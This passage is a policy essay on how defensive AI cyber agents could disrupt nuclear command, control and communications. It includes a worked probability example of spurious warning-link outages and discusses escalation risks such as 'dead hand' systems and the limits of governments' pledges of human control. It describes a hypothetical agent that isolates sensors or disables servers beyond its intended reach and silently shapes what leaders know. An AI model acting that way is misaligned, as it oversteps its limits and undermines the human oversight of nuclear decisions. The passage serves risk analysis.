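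If a defensive agent mistakenly isolated part of a nuclear command network, the outage could look like an attack on the nuclear deterrent. Suppose the chance that an attack begins in any given hour is 1 in 10,000, and that an attack would silence a warning link 90% of the time. If faults unrelated to an attack also silence the link once in 10,000 hours, there is a 47% chance that a dead link means an attack. Now suppose a defensive agent raises the rate of unrelated outages to once in 1,000 hours. The chance that a dead link means an attack falls to 8%, but unrelated outages occur about nine times a year instead of about once. Each one could cause panic, and staff who get used to them may dismiss a real attack.

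The agent could send a notice whenever it isolates a link, but an enemy might forge one to disguise an attack, so staff would need to confirm each notice through a separate channel. Meanwhile, a rival might see only the precautions, such as command aircraft taking off, and take them as preparation for nuclear war.

Responses outside the defended network are even riskier if they reach an enemy's nuclear systems. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that blinding an adversary could trigger a "dead hand", a fast, automated launch system like the one the Soviet Union developed. An agent may lack information about whether a server it disables also carries nuclear warnings.

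Shanahan is also concerned that errors in conventional systems could spread into nuclear decisions, particularly if leaders do not know that AI has shaped their information. A defensive agent on an ordinary surveillance network might isolate a sensor without any indication that nuclear staff rely on it. The network's owners should therefore trace where its data goes and put every feed that reaches NC3 on the agent's protected list.

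Governments' promises of human control differ in scope. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In March 2025 Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI to speed up decisions, but that "AI will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". On a Lawfare podcast, Keating questioned how reassuring a human decision is if all the information behind it comes from AI.

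In a 2022 UN paper, Britain, France and the United States promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The paper does not mention AI, but its wording would arguably cover an AI agent that cuts off a warning feed, because that changes what a leader knows. The agreement between Biden and Xi would not cover this case, since a human would still make the decision to launch. According to Shanahan, a draft of the US-led declaration on military AI contained language similar to the 2022 paper's, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.
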